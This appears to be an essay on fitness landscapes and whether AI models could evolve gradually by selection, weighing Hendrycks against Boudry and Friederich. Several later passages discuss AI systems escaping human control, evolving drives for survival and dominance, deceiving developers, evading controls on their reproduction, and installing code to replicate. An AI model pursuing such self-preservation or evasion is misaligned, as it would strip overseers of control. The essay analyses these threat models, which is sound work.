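# Do small changes to AI models bring small changes in success? Fitness landscapes and gradual Darwinian change in neural networks

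## What a smooth fitness landscape is and why gradual selection needs one

In evolutionary biology, a fitness landscape assigns each possible variant of an organism a fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, and specifies which variants count as neighbours. A landscape is smooth when neighbours have similar fitness, and rugged when it has many separate peaks and neighbours often differ greatly. Natural selection is usually thought to produce eyes and wings by accumulating small improvements, which it can do only where small changes mostly bring small gains or losses.

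Developers copy AI models, alter the copies, keep the ones that do well and drop the rest. This resembles evolution, and people disagree about whether it is evolution. The answer depends partly on the fitness landscape. If a slightly altered model usually does slightly better or worse than the original, selection among near-copies could build up capability over many rounds. If small changes instead make performance jump unpredictably, selection can build up little, and an engineer who can plan a design very different from the current one may do better.

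### Wright's peaks and valleys

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, at a congress in Ithaca, New York, where he had to explain a mathematical theory to general biologists. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) describes the two kinds of drawing he used. The first was a network in which each node stood for one combination of gene versions and each line connected two combinations that differed in a single gene. Five genes with two versions each give 32 combinations, each with five neighbours. The second was a contour map, with fitness as height. Wright knew the map left out a great deal, because he estimated that a real species has around 10<sup>1000</sup> possible gene combinations.

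Wright worried that selection could trap a species on a low peak in a rugged landscape. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) reprints the passage in which he wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while higher peaks may lie beyond valleys. Selection favours the fitter variant at each step, so it cannot take a population down through a valley to reach a higher peak. Wright proposed that if a species were split into small, partly isolated groups, chance could push some of them off their peaks, and the groups that reached better peaks could spread. More than seventy years later, biologists still disagreed about how often this happens.

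Wright expected many peaks because genes interact. In a 1931 letter to the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, he described groups of mutations that are harmful one at a time but work well together. Biologists call this interaction epistasis, meaning that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. Fisher thought instead that the number of stable peaks falls as the number of genes rises, and he pictured a single peak with ridges along it. Their disagreement matters for AI models, which can have billions of adjustable parts. Later work on very high-dimensional landscapes gives Fisher's view some support, since paths of nearly equal fitness can lead around an apparent valley.

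### A valley made of two genes

Two genes are enough to show the problem. Each has an old version (a or b) and a new one (A or B), and we can compare two sets of fitness values.

| Genotype | Smooth case | Valley case |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ab | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| aB | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the smooth case, a population that starts at ab can take the two mutations in either order, and each one spreads because it raises fitness. In the valley case, AB is just as fit as in the smooth case, but either mutation alone lowers fitness by a tenth, so selection removes the variants from which AB could most easily arise. Carriers of A alone decline by about 10% a generation relative to the rest of the population, so after 22 generations only a tenth of their original share remains.

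If the two mutations acted independently, their losses would add up and AB would have a fitness of 0.8. Its fitness is actually 1.2, and the difference of 0.4 is the epistasis. A lowers fitness by 0.1 next to b but raises it by 0.3 next to B, and B has the same effects next to a and A. Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. Other kinds of epistasis leave the uphill routes open. If AB in the smooth case had a fitness of 1.5, the genes would interact strongly, but both routes would still lead uphill. So epistasis is necessary for ruggedness, as Huang, Zhou and Li (2025) write in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, but it is not sufficient, and finding that changes interact does not yet show that there are valleys.

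A population can still get across. Both mutations may occur in the same birth, though if each occurs once in 100,000 births, the pair occurs once in ten billion. Or a few carriers of A may survive by luck, as Wright hoped, long enough to acquire B. Neither route is the steady accumulation people usually have in mind when they say selection built the eye.

### Why selection can bring change without adaptation

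The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in *Adaptation* (1978) that selection need not improve things. He set out three principles: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. These principles are necessary and sufficient for evolutionary change by natural selection, but they imply nothing about adaptation, the process by which organisms come to fit the problems that their surroundings pose.

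His example is a population of 100 insects with enough food for 100. A mutation that only doubles the number of eggs takes over, but the adult population stays at 100 because the food supply has not changed, and twice as many young die before adulthood. If the mutation instead doubles the efficiency with which an insect uses food, it also takes over, and the adult population rises to 200. Selection operated in both cases, but there is no general answer in either case to whether the insects are better adapted. More eggs protect against a sudden cold spell but expose the young to epidemics and predators that hunt them. A larger adult population is at greater risk from diseases that spread in crowds.

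Lewontin inferred what adaptation requires from cases where it clearly happened. Fish have fins, whales have flukes, penguins have paddles, and sea snakes have flat bodies. These unrelated lineages evolved similar body shapes for moving through water. Selection must therefore have been able to improve swimming while other things stayed roughly equal, and Lewontin concluded that this is possible only under two conditions.

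He called the first continuity, which means that small changes in a characteristic must bring only small changes in the organism's relations to its surroundings. For example, a very slight change in the shape of a fin cannot suddenly stop mates from recognising the fish or draw in new predators. The second, quasi-independence, means that a characteristic can change in many ways, some of which leave the rest of the organism undisturbed enough for selection to act on that characteristic.

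The two can fail separately. Longer leg bones may make a zebra faster, and its speed may rise smoothly with their length, but longer bones may also break more easily and take more resources to grow. If every way of lengthening the leg had such drawbacks, selection for speed would get nowhere even on a perfectly continuous landscape. It can also be hard to tell which characteristics to consider. The human chin is a by-product of two growth fields in the lower jaw shrinking at different rates, but biologists spent years trying to explain it as an adaptation before they saw this. Anyone who asks whether an AI model's "reasoning" can improve without harm to its "writing" may likewise be naming parts that do not vary as units.

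Continuity still allows many small steps to add up to a large change. Lewontin suggests that the bony plates of the dinosaur *Stegosaurus* may have grown because animals with slightly larger plates could feed longer in the heat. At a certain size, the plates might also have begun to frighten predators. A gradual change in size would then have given the plates a new function, even though no generation differed much from the last. Similarly, a new kind of ability in an AI model is not by itself evidence of a rugged landscape, because that depends on how large a step produced it.

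Lewontin's backward reasoning is harder to apply to AI than to fins. It works for fins because selection made them. Engineers planned much of what AI models are, so the existence of capable models does not prove that a smooth path led to them. Researchers have to measure whether small changes to a model bring small changes in its success.

### Continuity as a matter of degree

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith scores populations on several scales rather than simply asking whether they meet the conditions for selection. O'Connor's (2012) review of the book lists five. H is the fidelity of heredity, or how reliably offspring resemble their parents. V is the abundance of variation. α is competitive interaction, or how much members of the population compete over reproduction. C is the continuity of the fitness landscape, which is high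 when small differences between variants go with small differences in fitness. S is the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic features, such as limb length, rather than on accidents, such as lightning strikes.

Godfrey-Smith calls populations with high scores paradigm Darwinian populations, and these can evolve new and useful structures. Marginal populations have the same features only in part, and may change through something like selection without building anything complicated.

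Readers of the book describe the effect of low C differently. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews writes that adaptive evolution stops being possible, because small changes bring large and unpredictable jumps in fitness. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the symposium by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), the philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that no climbable path leads to the best arrangements, so populations get stuck on poor ones. Dennett's version is better, because a population on a rugged landscape still has fitter and less fit members, and selection still sorts them. The population climbs the nearest peak and stops there, possibly after very little improvement. When S is low as well, who reproduces depends on circumstances, and Burian (2010), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes the result as extreme drift, even where heredity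 is reliable.

Burian summarizes the paradigm case with a useful qualification, that *most* changes *normally* make only incremental differences to fitness. For every organism, some single mutations are lethal. So a single tiny edit that wrecks an AI model would not show that C is low for such models.

O'Connor's more serious complaint is that an average could give the same C to two populations in which selection would go very differently. One population's landscape might be moderately continuous everywhere, while the other's is half flat and half rugged. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his scales may support only scores like "high" and "low", but O'Connor replies that this doesn't help, because it is unclear which of the two populations should score higher. She is right, so a verdict on AI models needs to specify which region of the landscape and which kind of change it covers.

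### A landscape with a dial

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised a mathematical model in which ruggedness can vary from none to the maximum. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes an organism or protein with N parts, each of which has two possible states in the simplest version. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts, so K sets the amount of epistasis. The model assigns each part a random contribution for every combination of those K + 1 states, and total fitness is the sum or average of the N contributions.

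When K = 0, the parts do not interact. Each part's better state is the same regardless of the states of the other parts, so the landscape has exactly one peak, and every uphill path ends there.

At K = N − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so a variant's fitness gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) gives a short argument for the expected number of peaks. A variant and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent fitness values, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so any variant is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). With 2<sup>N</sup> variants, the expected number of peaks is 2<sup>N</sup>/(N + 1), which is about 93 for N = 10 and nearly 50,000 for N = 20. Kauffman and Weinberger illustrate a case with N = 4 by ranking 16 short protein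 chains at random. Their example has three peaks, and the formula predicts 3.2.

A population on such a landscape soon reaches a peak and stops improving. Durrett and Limic report a rough argument that a walk from a random start to randomly chosen fitter neighbours takes about log<sub>2</sub> N steps to reach a peak, which is a little over three steps when N is 10.

Between the extremes, the number of peaks can be misleading. Durrett and Limic simulated a landscape with N = 256 and K = 1, so each part depended on one other, and it had about 70 trillion peaks. But the typical peak differed from the highest one in only 40 to 75 parts, whereas two variants picked at random differ in about 128. Their theorems also show that most peaks in a large landscape of this kind have about the same height. A population that gets stuck on one of these peaks has still climbed a long way, and roughly toward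 the highest one.

It is unclear how closely real fitness landscapes resemble the NK model. Kauffman and Weinberger applied it to antibodies, which improve over some six to eight mutations during an immune response, and had to set K at about 40 to match that number. They could then check the tuned model against other facts, such as the finding that mutations at some sites hardly matter while those at others ruin the antibody. No one has grounds to think that the interactions in an AI model follow Kauffman's random draws, but the NK model is useful here for showing what interaction alone does to a landscape.

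### Measuring ruggedness

The obvious measure is the number of local peaks, usually as a share of all variants. But checking whether a variant is a peak requires knowing the fitness of all its neighbours.

A second measure of smoothness needs only a sample of variants. A random walk starts at any variant and moves to a random neighbour at each step, giving a series of fitness values. The correlation between each value and the next is close to 1 on a smooth landscape and close to 0 where a variant's fitness does not help predict its neighbour's. In the NK model, one change redraws K + 1 of the N fitness contributions and leaves the rest unchanged, so the correlation between neighbours is on average 1 − (K + 1)/N. With N = 10, it is 0.9 at K = 0, 0.5 at K = 4 and 0 at K = 9.

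Both measures become less reliable when data are missing. Huang and colleagues wrote software that computes 20 such features from laboratory measurements, and they tested it on an artificial NK landscape. When they deleted half of the variants, the walk correlation fell from 0.115 to 0.055, though the landscape itself had not changed. They also left out 168 of the 217 protein datasets in one large collection, because these covered only single mutations of one starting protein and so gave little information about more distant variants. An experiment that makes small changes to one trained AI model has the same limitation, because it can show how steep the landscape is around that model but not how many other peaks there are.

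### From organisms to AI models

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Their behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on its training examples. Gradient descent, the standard way to reduce the loss, repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers it fastest. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the network learns from a very large and general body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to fit the model for some purpose.

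A network's weight space is the set of all possible settings of its weights. Design space also includes the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the training data and the training settings.

People don't adopt a model for its loss, so loss plotted over weight space is not a fitness landscape, although it looks like one turned upside down. A change in the weights affects a model's success in three steps. First, it changes the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs. The new behaviour then raises or lowers the model's measured capability, such as its score on a programming test. Finally, capability affects competitive success, which is how much people use the model, copy it, build on it or keep it in service compared with its rivals.

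Biologists face a shorter version of this chain. Pigliucci, in *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces*, splits the path from genes to fitness into a map from genes to bodily traits and a map from traits to fitness, and notes that hardly anyone has joined the two. Where researchers have worked out the first map, it can lead from many sequences to the same trait. RNA molecules 30 units long, built from only two kinds of unit, have about a billion possible sequences. These fold into about 220,000 shapes with one pair of units and only about 1,000 with another. Many changes in sequence therefore leave the fold unchanged.

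If the first step can magnify a difference at most twofold, the second fivefold and the third tenfold, the whole chain can magnify it at most a hundredfold. So if all three steps are gentle, the path from weights to success is gentle too. One steep step can make the whole path steep, as when customers all move to whichever model is slightly ahead. A later step can also hide an earlier jump, if a model's behaviour changes sharply in a way that no test covers and no user notices. Evidence that fine-tuning changes behaviour gradually is therefore evidence about the first step only.

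Success also depends on the competition. Lewontin points out that a numerous and secure species may die out when a new form appears that reproduces faster on the same resources. Similarly, an AI model whose weights never change can lose its place the day a rival comes out.

### What counts as a small change

The valley in the two-gene example exists only because the neighbour rule allowed one gene to change at a time. If variants that differ in both genes also count as neighbours, ab lies next to AB and the valley is gone, although no fitness value has changed. Sexual reproduction has a related effect, since a quarter of the offspring of an Ab parent and an aB parent are AB if the genes assort independently. Ruggedness therefore depends on both the fitness values and the neighbour rule, which is why the software of Huang and colleagues has to define the neighbours before it can compute anything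 else.

In genetics the choice of distance measure is fairly natural, because mutations often occur one at a time. Neural networks have no such natural choice, and a change can be called small only relative to a stated measure. Suppose we add 0.001 to every weight in a model with a billion weights. The straight-line distance between the old and new settings is 0.001 times the square root of a billion, or about 32. Adding 32 to a single weight of the original model moves it the same distance. But the first change alters a billion times as many weights as the second, and its largest alteration to any one weight is about 32,000 times smaller.

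Godfrey-Smith's C is about how much difference a change makes at the sizes that actually occur. The outputs of most networks are mathematically continuous functions of their weights, but this guarantees only that a small enough change will have as little effect as one likes. The sizes that occur depend on the variation operator, the process that produces new variants. The direction of change matters too. Random noise pushes the weights in an arbitrary direction, while fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss. Even if both move the weights equally far, they may reach very different parts of the landscape, so the same weight space could be rugged for a population that varies by noise and smooth for one that varies by fine-tuning. Model merging, which combines the weights of two or more trained models, gives each model yet another set of neighbours.

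When an engineer redesigns a network, the distance in weight space between the old and new versions may be undefined. Changing the number of layers can be a minor edit for the engineer, taking one line of code, but the new network has a different number of weights and therefore no position in the old weight space. Some or all of it must also be trained before anyone can tell how well it performs.

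## The view that AI advances by designed leaps

Engineers need not change AI models a little at a time, which is one reason to doubt that the models evolve as animals do. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had argued that AI systems in a competitive economy satisfy Lewontin's three principles, so natural selection will act on them and favour selfish and power-seeking ones. Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding satisfies the same principles, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. The principles are minimum conditions, and a population can meet them while differing greatly from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution.

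They list abundant variation, accurate copying, a division between reproductive cells and body cells, and a relatively smooth fitness landscape among the marks of a paradigm case. They say that AI may change in large steps, that intelligent agents direct those steps, and that developers borrow from one another's work, but they never say that the fitness landscape for AI is rugged.

### Why engineers can leap

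The case for designed leaps begins with how accurately computers copy files. Cells make about one error in every 100,000 units of DNA they copy, before proofreading and repair remove at least 99% of the errors. The remaining errors produce new variants for selection to act on. Computer copying errors supply very little variation, and Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they multiply without varying. Boudry and Friederich leave open where variation among AI systems will mainly come from, but if copying errors are this rare, most of it has to come from people or programs that change models on purpose.

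Someone who changes a model on purpose usually has some idea of what the change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this with aircraft design, which relies on both physics and trial and error. An engineer who understands aerodynamics can design a wing unlike any existing one and still have reason to expect it to work. Boudry and Friederich therefore think AI may advance through "wholesale replacements" and leaps designed from scratch, whether by humans or by self-improving AI systems.

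The argument for designed leaps could have been stronger. Natural selection can use an intermediate form only if that form survives and reproduces, whereas an engineer can keep working on a half-finished design as long as there is funding. A company can spend months on a new kind of network that performs worse than its current product while it continues to sell that product. A developer with foresight and money can therefore cross a valley of worse designs between two good ones, which selection among the models on sale could not do.

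Boudry and Friederich give no measurements of how often AI developers make leaps. They first write that AI *may* change by leaps, and a paragraph later they treat leaps in technology as a fact that needs explaining. In a later passage on markets, though, they say that companies sometimes design products from scratch but that products much more often descend from earlier ones. This seems closer to the truth about AI, where many new models are altered copies of old ones.

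### Ruggedness, step size and direction

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers make large changes to their models and that these changes are directed, meaning that developers choose them because they expect them to help. Neither claim implies that the fitness landscape is rugged. Ruggedness depends on how much success would differ between slightly different variants, including those nobody builds.

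In the two-gene example from the previous section, an engineer who goes straight from ab to AB gains 0.2 in both the smooth case and the valley case. Someone who sees only the old and new designs therefore cannot tell whether the variants in between would have been better or worse than the old one. Finding out requires building and testing Ab and aB.

Developers also have reasons to take large steps even on a smooth landscape. If each training run or product launch has a high fixed cost, it is cheaper to combine several small improvements and release them together. Customers may not switch for a gain they can hardly notice. And a release that looks like a leap from outside may follow hundreds of small experiments that the company did not make public.

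Leaps succeed more because of their direction than their size. Suppose a design has 20 parts that do not interact, so the landscape is perfectly smooth, and 15 of them are already in their better state. An engineer who knows which five are wrong can fix them all at once, but could also fix them one at a time and gain at every step. Someone who changes one part at random has a one in four chance of improving the design. Someone who changes ten parts at random has no chance, because the change fixes at most five parts and breaks at least five. Successful leaps are therefore evidence that engineers know something about what they are changing, not that small steps would have failed.

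Steps can also be small and directed, as in gradient descent, or large and undirected, as when an error in cell division duplicates a whole chromosome.

Critics of evolutionary theories of culture often treat direction and step size as one thing. Mesoudi (2021), in *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive*, describes scholars who reject such theories because people create new ideas and tools on purpose, rather than blindly and incrementally. Mesoudi agrees that people direct cultural variation in various ways but denies that this invalidates cultural evolution. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports Godfrey-Smith's argument that improvements can still accumulate gradually when people apply a good deal of intelligence. Once a useful practice has spread, more people work from it, which makes it more likely that one of them will find the next improvement.

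Godfrey-Smith separates the two in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting in Santa Fe. He places cultures on three axes, which are comprehension (how well people understand what they are doing), centralization, and saltation (change by jumps). A culture is more Darwinian when it scores low on all three. The smoothness of the landscape is not one of these axes. Direction is missing from the five scales described in the previous section, but Godfrey-Smith called that list "obviously incomplete", as O'Connor notes in her review, so Boudry and Friederich can add direction to it. They also call it the most important difference between AI and paradigm evolution.

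They may be right about that, and direction can matter a great deal even when there is no fitness valley to cross. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares mathematical models of populations that adapt by selection alone with ones whose members also learn or direct their own search. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, because it can only spread behaviour that some individuals already have. When learning is effective enough, the self-directed populations adapt fastest in the long run. Rarity is enough to cause the delay in this model, so the advantage of directed change does not show that the landscape is rugged.

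### Small changes with large effects

Boudry and Friederich say that paradigm evolution proceeds mostly by small variations, and they specify in a footnote that they mean small *genetic* variations. A single mutation can sometimes have a large effect on the body. For example, a change in a Hox gene, which helps determine which body parts develop where, can give an animal an extra limb. Large genetic changes can also happen in one generation, but they are not typical.

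The footnote's distinction between the size of a change and the size of its effect is important for AI. The mutation that adds a limb is a small genetic change with a large effect on the body. Similarly, a developer might alter a few weights and get a model that behaves very differently, or replace the whole architecture and get one that users can barely tell from its predecessor. When we call a change a leap, we have to say whether we mean a leap in design, behaviour, measured capability or competitive success. Boudry and Friederich mean leaps in design, while the continuity of a fitness landscape is about how differences between variants translate into differences in success.

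Mutations like the one that adds a limb do not by themselves make a landscape rugged, since Burian's qualification allows exceptions. They also do not violate Lewontin's continuity condition, which requires that a small change in a *characteristic* have small consequences. An extra limb is a large change in a characteristic, even if the genetic change behind it is small, and the body's relation to its surroundings could still be continuous. Selection would work poorly if most mutations behaved this way, since small changes in the body could then hardly arise. The footnote does not address how often small changes to an AI model have similarly large effects.

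### Borrowing between lineages

In paradigm cases of natural selection, offspring inherit only from their parents, and lines of descent branch like a tree. AI developers also take ideas from rivals and from older models outside their own line of descent, especially when companies publish their models openly. Boudry and Friederich argue that this tangles the lineages, so natural selection "loses traction".

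The argument is sound for selection among whole models. Suppose one company finds a training method that makes its model clearly better. The company's models and their descendants may take over much of the market if rivals need three years to work out the method. But if rivals copy it within a month, every model improves and hardly any customers switch. The method has then spread without its inventor's lineage gaining on the others, so a lineage's success is weak evidence of the quality of the ideas that began in it.

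But adaptations still accumulate when lineages borrow from each other, and borrowing can speed up the process. Bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that this saves them from waiting for the right mutations. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such gene transfer is common in bacteria, yet bacteria adapt very well. In the example of the training method, the method itself spreads because it works, so selection may still act on methods even when it no longer shapes models.

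Successful borrowing between AI developers is also some evidence against an extremely rugged landscape. If the effect of each change depended heavily on everything else in the model, a technique that helped one company's model would be about as likely to harm another's as to improve it. The more often borrowed techniques work, the more it seems that developers can improve parts of a model without upsetting the rest, which is close to Lewontin's quasi-independence. The evidence is weak because developers often adapt what they borrow and seldom publicise failed attempts.

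### Breeders and who does the selecting

*The Selfish Machine?* mainly argues that AI systems are domesticated and will therefore tend to acquire the traits that people select for. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Domestication does not make AI systems safe. An army could breed them for lethality, just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression. But because they are domesticated, selection alone does not imply that they will become selfish.

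Boudry extended the argument in 2026, after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems might soon evolve outside human control. He published a letter in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that, according to his *What Does AI Want?* (2026), condenses his earlier essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). In the essay, he responds to the objection that no central authority controls AI, since users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify models. Boudry argues that many selectors with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and often without intending to.

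Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry makes a similar reply here, pointing out that an agent's chance to produce offspring depends largely on its scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming tasks that humans chose.

These replies are about who does the selecting, which does not settle whether the landscape is smooth. The selector's wishes help determine which variants are fit, but a human breeder can keep every agent that scores one point higher, which rewards small gains, or keep only those that pass a fixed score, which gives no reward for gains below it. An environment without humans could impose either rule. Central control does not require leaps either. Godfrey-Smith observes that even a highly centralized society can change by trial and error.

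The comparison with breeding fits gradual change better than designed leaps. Breeders produced the poodle by breeding from the dogs they liked best for many generations, not by designing it from scratch. This works only if slightly different dogs are slightly better or worse for the purpose. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply generation after generation. His prediction holds only if slight differences in quality lead to differences in success that last long enough to accumulate.

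The comparison also weakens their reason for expecting leaps, which was that engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change. Elsewhere in the paper they concede that engineers understand deep learning systems poorly and often fail to predict their behaviour. If this continues, they write, AI engineering may return to something like traditional breeding, with more trial and error and less theory. Crop breeders still use such methods. They cause random mutations with radiation and keep the useful plants, guiding the selection but not the variation. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward traits. Boudry grants that this is probably true and adds that breeders chose dogs this way for millennia. This is a fair defence of the claim that AI is domesticated, but a breeder who cannot see why one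 animal is better than another cannot design a very different one, and has to work with the small differences that turn up.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and competed for many generations, they would probably evolve drives for survival and dominance. Selection could build such drives step by step only if the landscape let improvements accumulate. On a very rugged landscape, escaped systems would tend to get stuck on poor peaks, and there would be less to fear from their evolution. The warning therefore assumes that AI systems, or at least those that escape, could face a landscape smooth enough to climb.

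## The view that AI systems can evolve step by step

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets much weaker conditions for AI evolution than Boudry and Friederich do in their reply to him. He says that natural selection needs only Lewontin's three principles, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. AI agents vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They differ in fitness because people copy and adopt accurate or cheap agents more than others. Retention means that new versions resemble earlier ones, and Hendrycks defines it broadly. In his lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he counts fine-tuning and imitation as retention, and even training a model from scratch if developers reuse architectures and datasets that worked before.

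These conditions put no limit on the size of a step. But Hendrycks expects small steps to add up, and writes that "many rapid microevolutionary adaptations result in large macroevolutionary transformations". One of his examples is the web browser, which developers patch weekly and which changes more deeply from year to year. If the AI population changed radically within a year, he would say that many generations had passed quickly, each resembling the one before. His view assumes that small changes to AI models accumulate as improvements to a browser do.

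### What the three conditions leave open

Hendrycks supports his conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average of any trait z over one generation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers any difference between the copies and their parents.

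Suppose two agents are equally common and score 60 and 70 on a test. Users copy the weaker one once and the stronger one three times. If the copies are exact, the average score rises from 65 to 67.5. If instead every copy is slightly altered and scores on average 4 points below its parent, the average falls to 63.5, even though users preferred the better agent just as strongly.

On a more rugged landscape, good variants tend to lose more in this way, because their neighbours are little better than variants picked at random. In an appendix, Hendrycks states his conditions more strictly and requires that variation persist "without developmental bias", which a steady loss of 4 points would violate. Whether AI models meet this strict version therefore depends partly on their fitness landscape. In his slides, he gives a much weaker version and says that AI usually meets the retention condition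 because the correlation between versions of an agent is usually not zero. Even in the NK model with N = 10 and K = 8, where the landscape is almost as rugged as the model allows, neighbours have a fitness correlation of 0.1.

Hendrycks also points out that AI generations can be very short, so millions or billions of them could pass in a human lifetime. This speed helps only while small changes can still improve fitness. By the rough argument that Durrett and Limic report, an uphill walk on a maximally rugged landscape with a million parts stops after about 20 steps, and a billion more generations of small steps would not take it any higher.

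### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a more detailed case in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and humans gradually lose control. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this distinction is close to the one he and Friederich drew between domestication and blind evolution.

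The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives examples of both from the paper. AutoML-Zero, a breeder system, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. In Tierra, an ecosystem that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, self-replicating programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' code for part of the copying. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Nobody had written these strategies in advance, so selection can accumulate improvements in software. But these were short programs, and mutating one is very different from fine-tuning a large neural network.

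The authors doubt that human breeders would stay in control. Cattle breeders selected for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a model deceive them, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, explains in its press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In Lewontin's terms, the authors doubt that intelligence and controllability are quasi-independent. They may be right, but if some ways of raising intelligence leave controllability unchanged, breeders who could measure both might favour those.

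They also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for variants that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Evasion can build up gradually only if a slightly more evasive variant does slightly better. If the control catches every variant that evades it only partly, selection can't favor small improvements in evasion, although a variant that evaded it completely by chance would still spread.

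### Inheriting what a model has learned

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to inherit acquired traits, because developers can copy a model's weights after it has learned something. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian. It would be as if a blacksmith's children were born with the strong arms their parent got from hammering. Suppose training on the job adds 3 points to a model's score. If each generation starts from the previous one's trained weights, and training continues to help as much, ten generations gain 30 points. If every generation starts from the original weights instead, the total gain stays at 3 points.

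Lamarckian inheritance speeds up a climb, but it does not by itself cross a valley, since gradient descent also follows a slope. It also changes what selection contributes, because training produces the 30 points in this example and selection at most determines which trained models developers copy.

Learning can also help in another way, even when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Suppose a skill requires 20 correct settings and is worthless if even one is wrong. Without learning, an agent born with 19 correct settings does no better than one born with none, so selection cannot favor it. If agents can find some of the settings by trial and error, an agent with five left to find has to try at most 32 combinations, while one with ten left may have to try 1,024. Agents born closer to the solution find it sooner and do better, so learning creates a slope around a previously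 isolated peak in the fitness landscape.

This is a form of the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours genetic variants that make a useful behaviour easier to learn. *Instrumental succession* (2026) credits Hinton and Nowlan with first demonstrating it in neural networks in 1987. The paper compares pretraining to both Lamarckian inheritance and the Baldwin effect, because habits of expression that people learned become part of a language model from the start. But this transfer runs from people to a model, and evolution among models would need transfers from one model to the next. An altered model may also perform very badly before retraining and well afterwards, so the same change can look like a cliff or a gentle slope in the fitness landscape, depending on when someone tests the model.

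### Taking in a working module

A population can also change by taking in parts that already work. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to reuse public code, recombine through model merging, and exchange adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train for one purpose and attach to a model. According to Open Forum's report on the paper, a language model might work out which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find and install the code for it.

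The authors compare this with gene transfer in bacteria. In *From Trading Genes to Crafting New Tricks*, Rocha calls genes that work in a new host without modification "plug-and-play" functions. These genes can immediately make a bacterium highly resistant to antibiotics, and they can come from lineages that separated billions of years ago.

Suppose a bacterium needs five genes to break down a poison, and each gene slows its growth by 1% until all five are present. A lineage that collected them one at a time would grow about 4% more slowly just before it gained the last gene, and selection would probably have eliminated it by then. But a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that can pass between cells, might carry all five genes, so a cell could cross this fitness valley in a single transfer. The transfer makes two distant variants neighbours, so the argument from modules does not depend on the landscape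 between them being smooth.

It does need modules that work in their new surroundings, and in bacteria, transferred genes often don't. Rocha reports that bacteria quickly lose most newly acquired genes. The host often barely uses a foreign gene, and some foreign genes reduce its fitness or are toxic. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) describes gene transfer as a "double-edged sword" for this reason. AI modules probably vary a good deal in how easily they transfer. A model can use an external calculator without changing its weights, whereas an adapter usually works only with the model developers trained it for, or a close relative.

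### Spreading a variant and building one

When a population receives a finished module, most of the adaptation is already in the module, and selection mainly spreads it. In the poison example, selection multiplies the descendants of one cell that has five working genes. If one available module in a thousand helps, picking it out takes about ten yes-or-no choices. Writing out a single gene of 1,000 DNA units takes up to 2,000 such choices, although many of the units could vary without harm.

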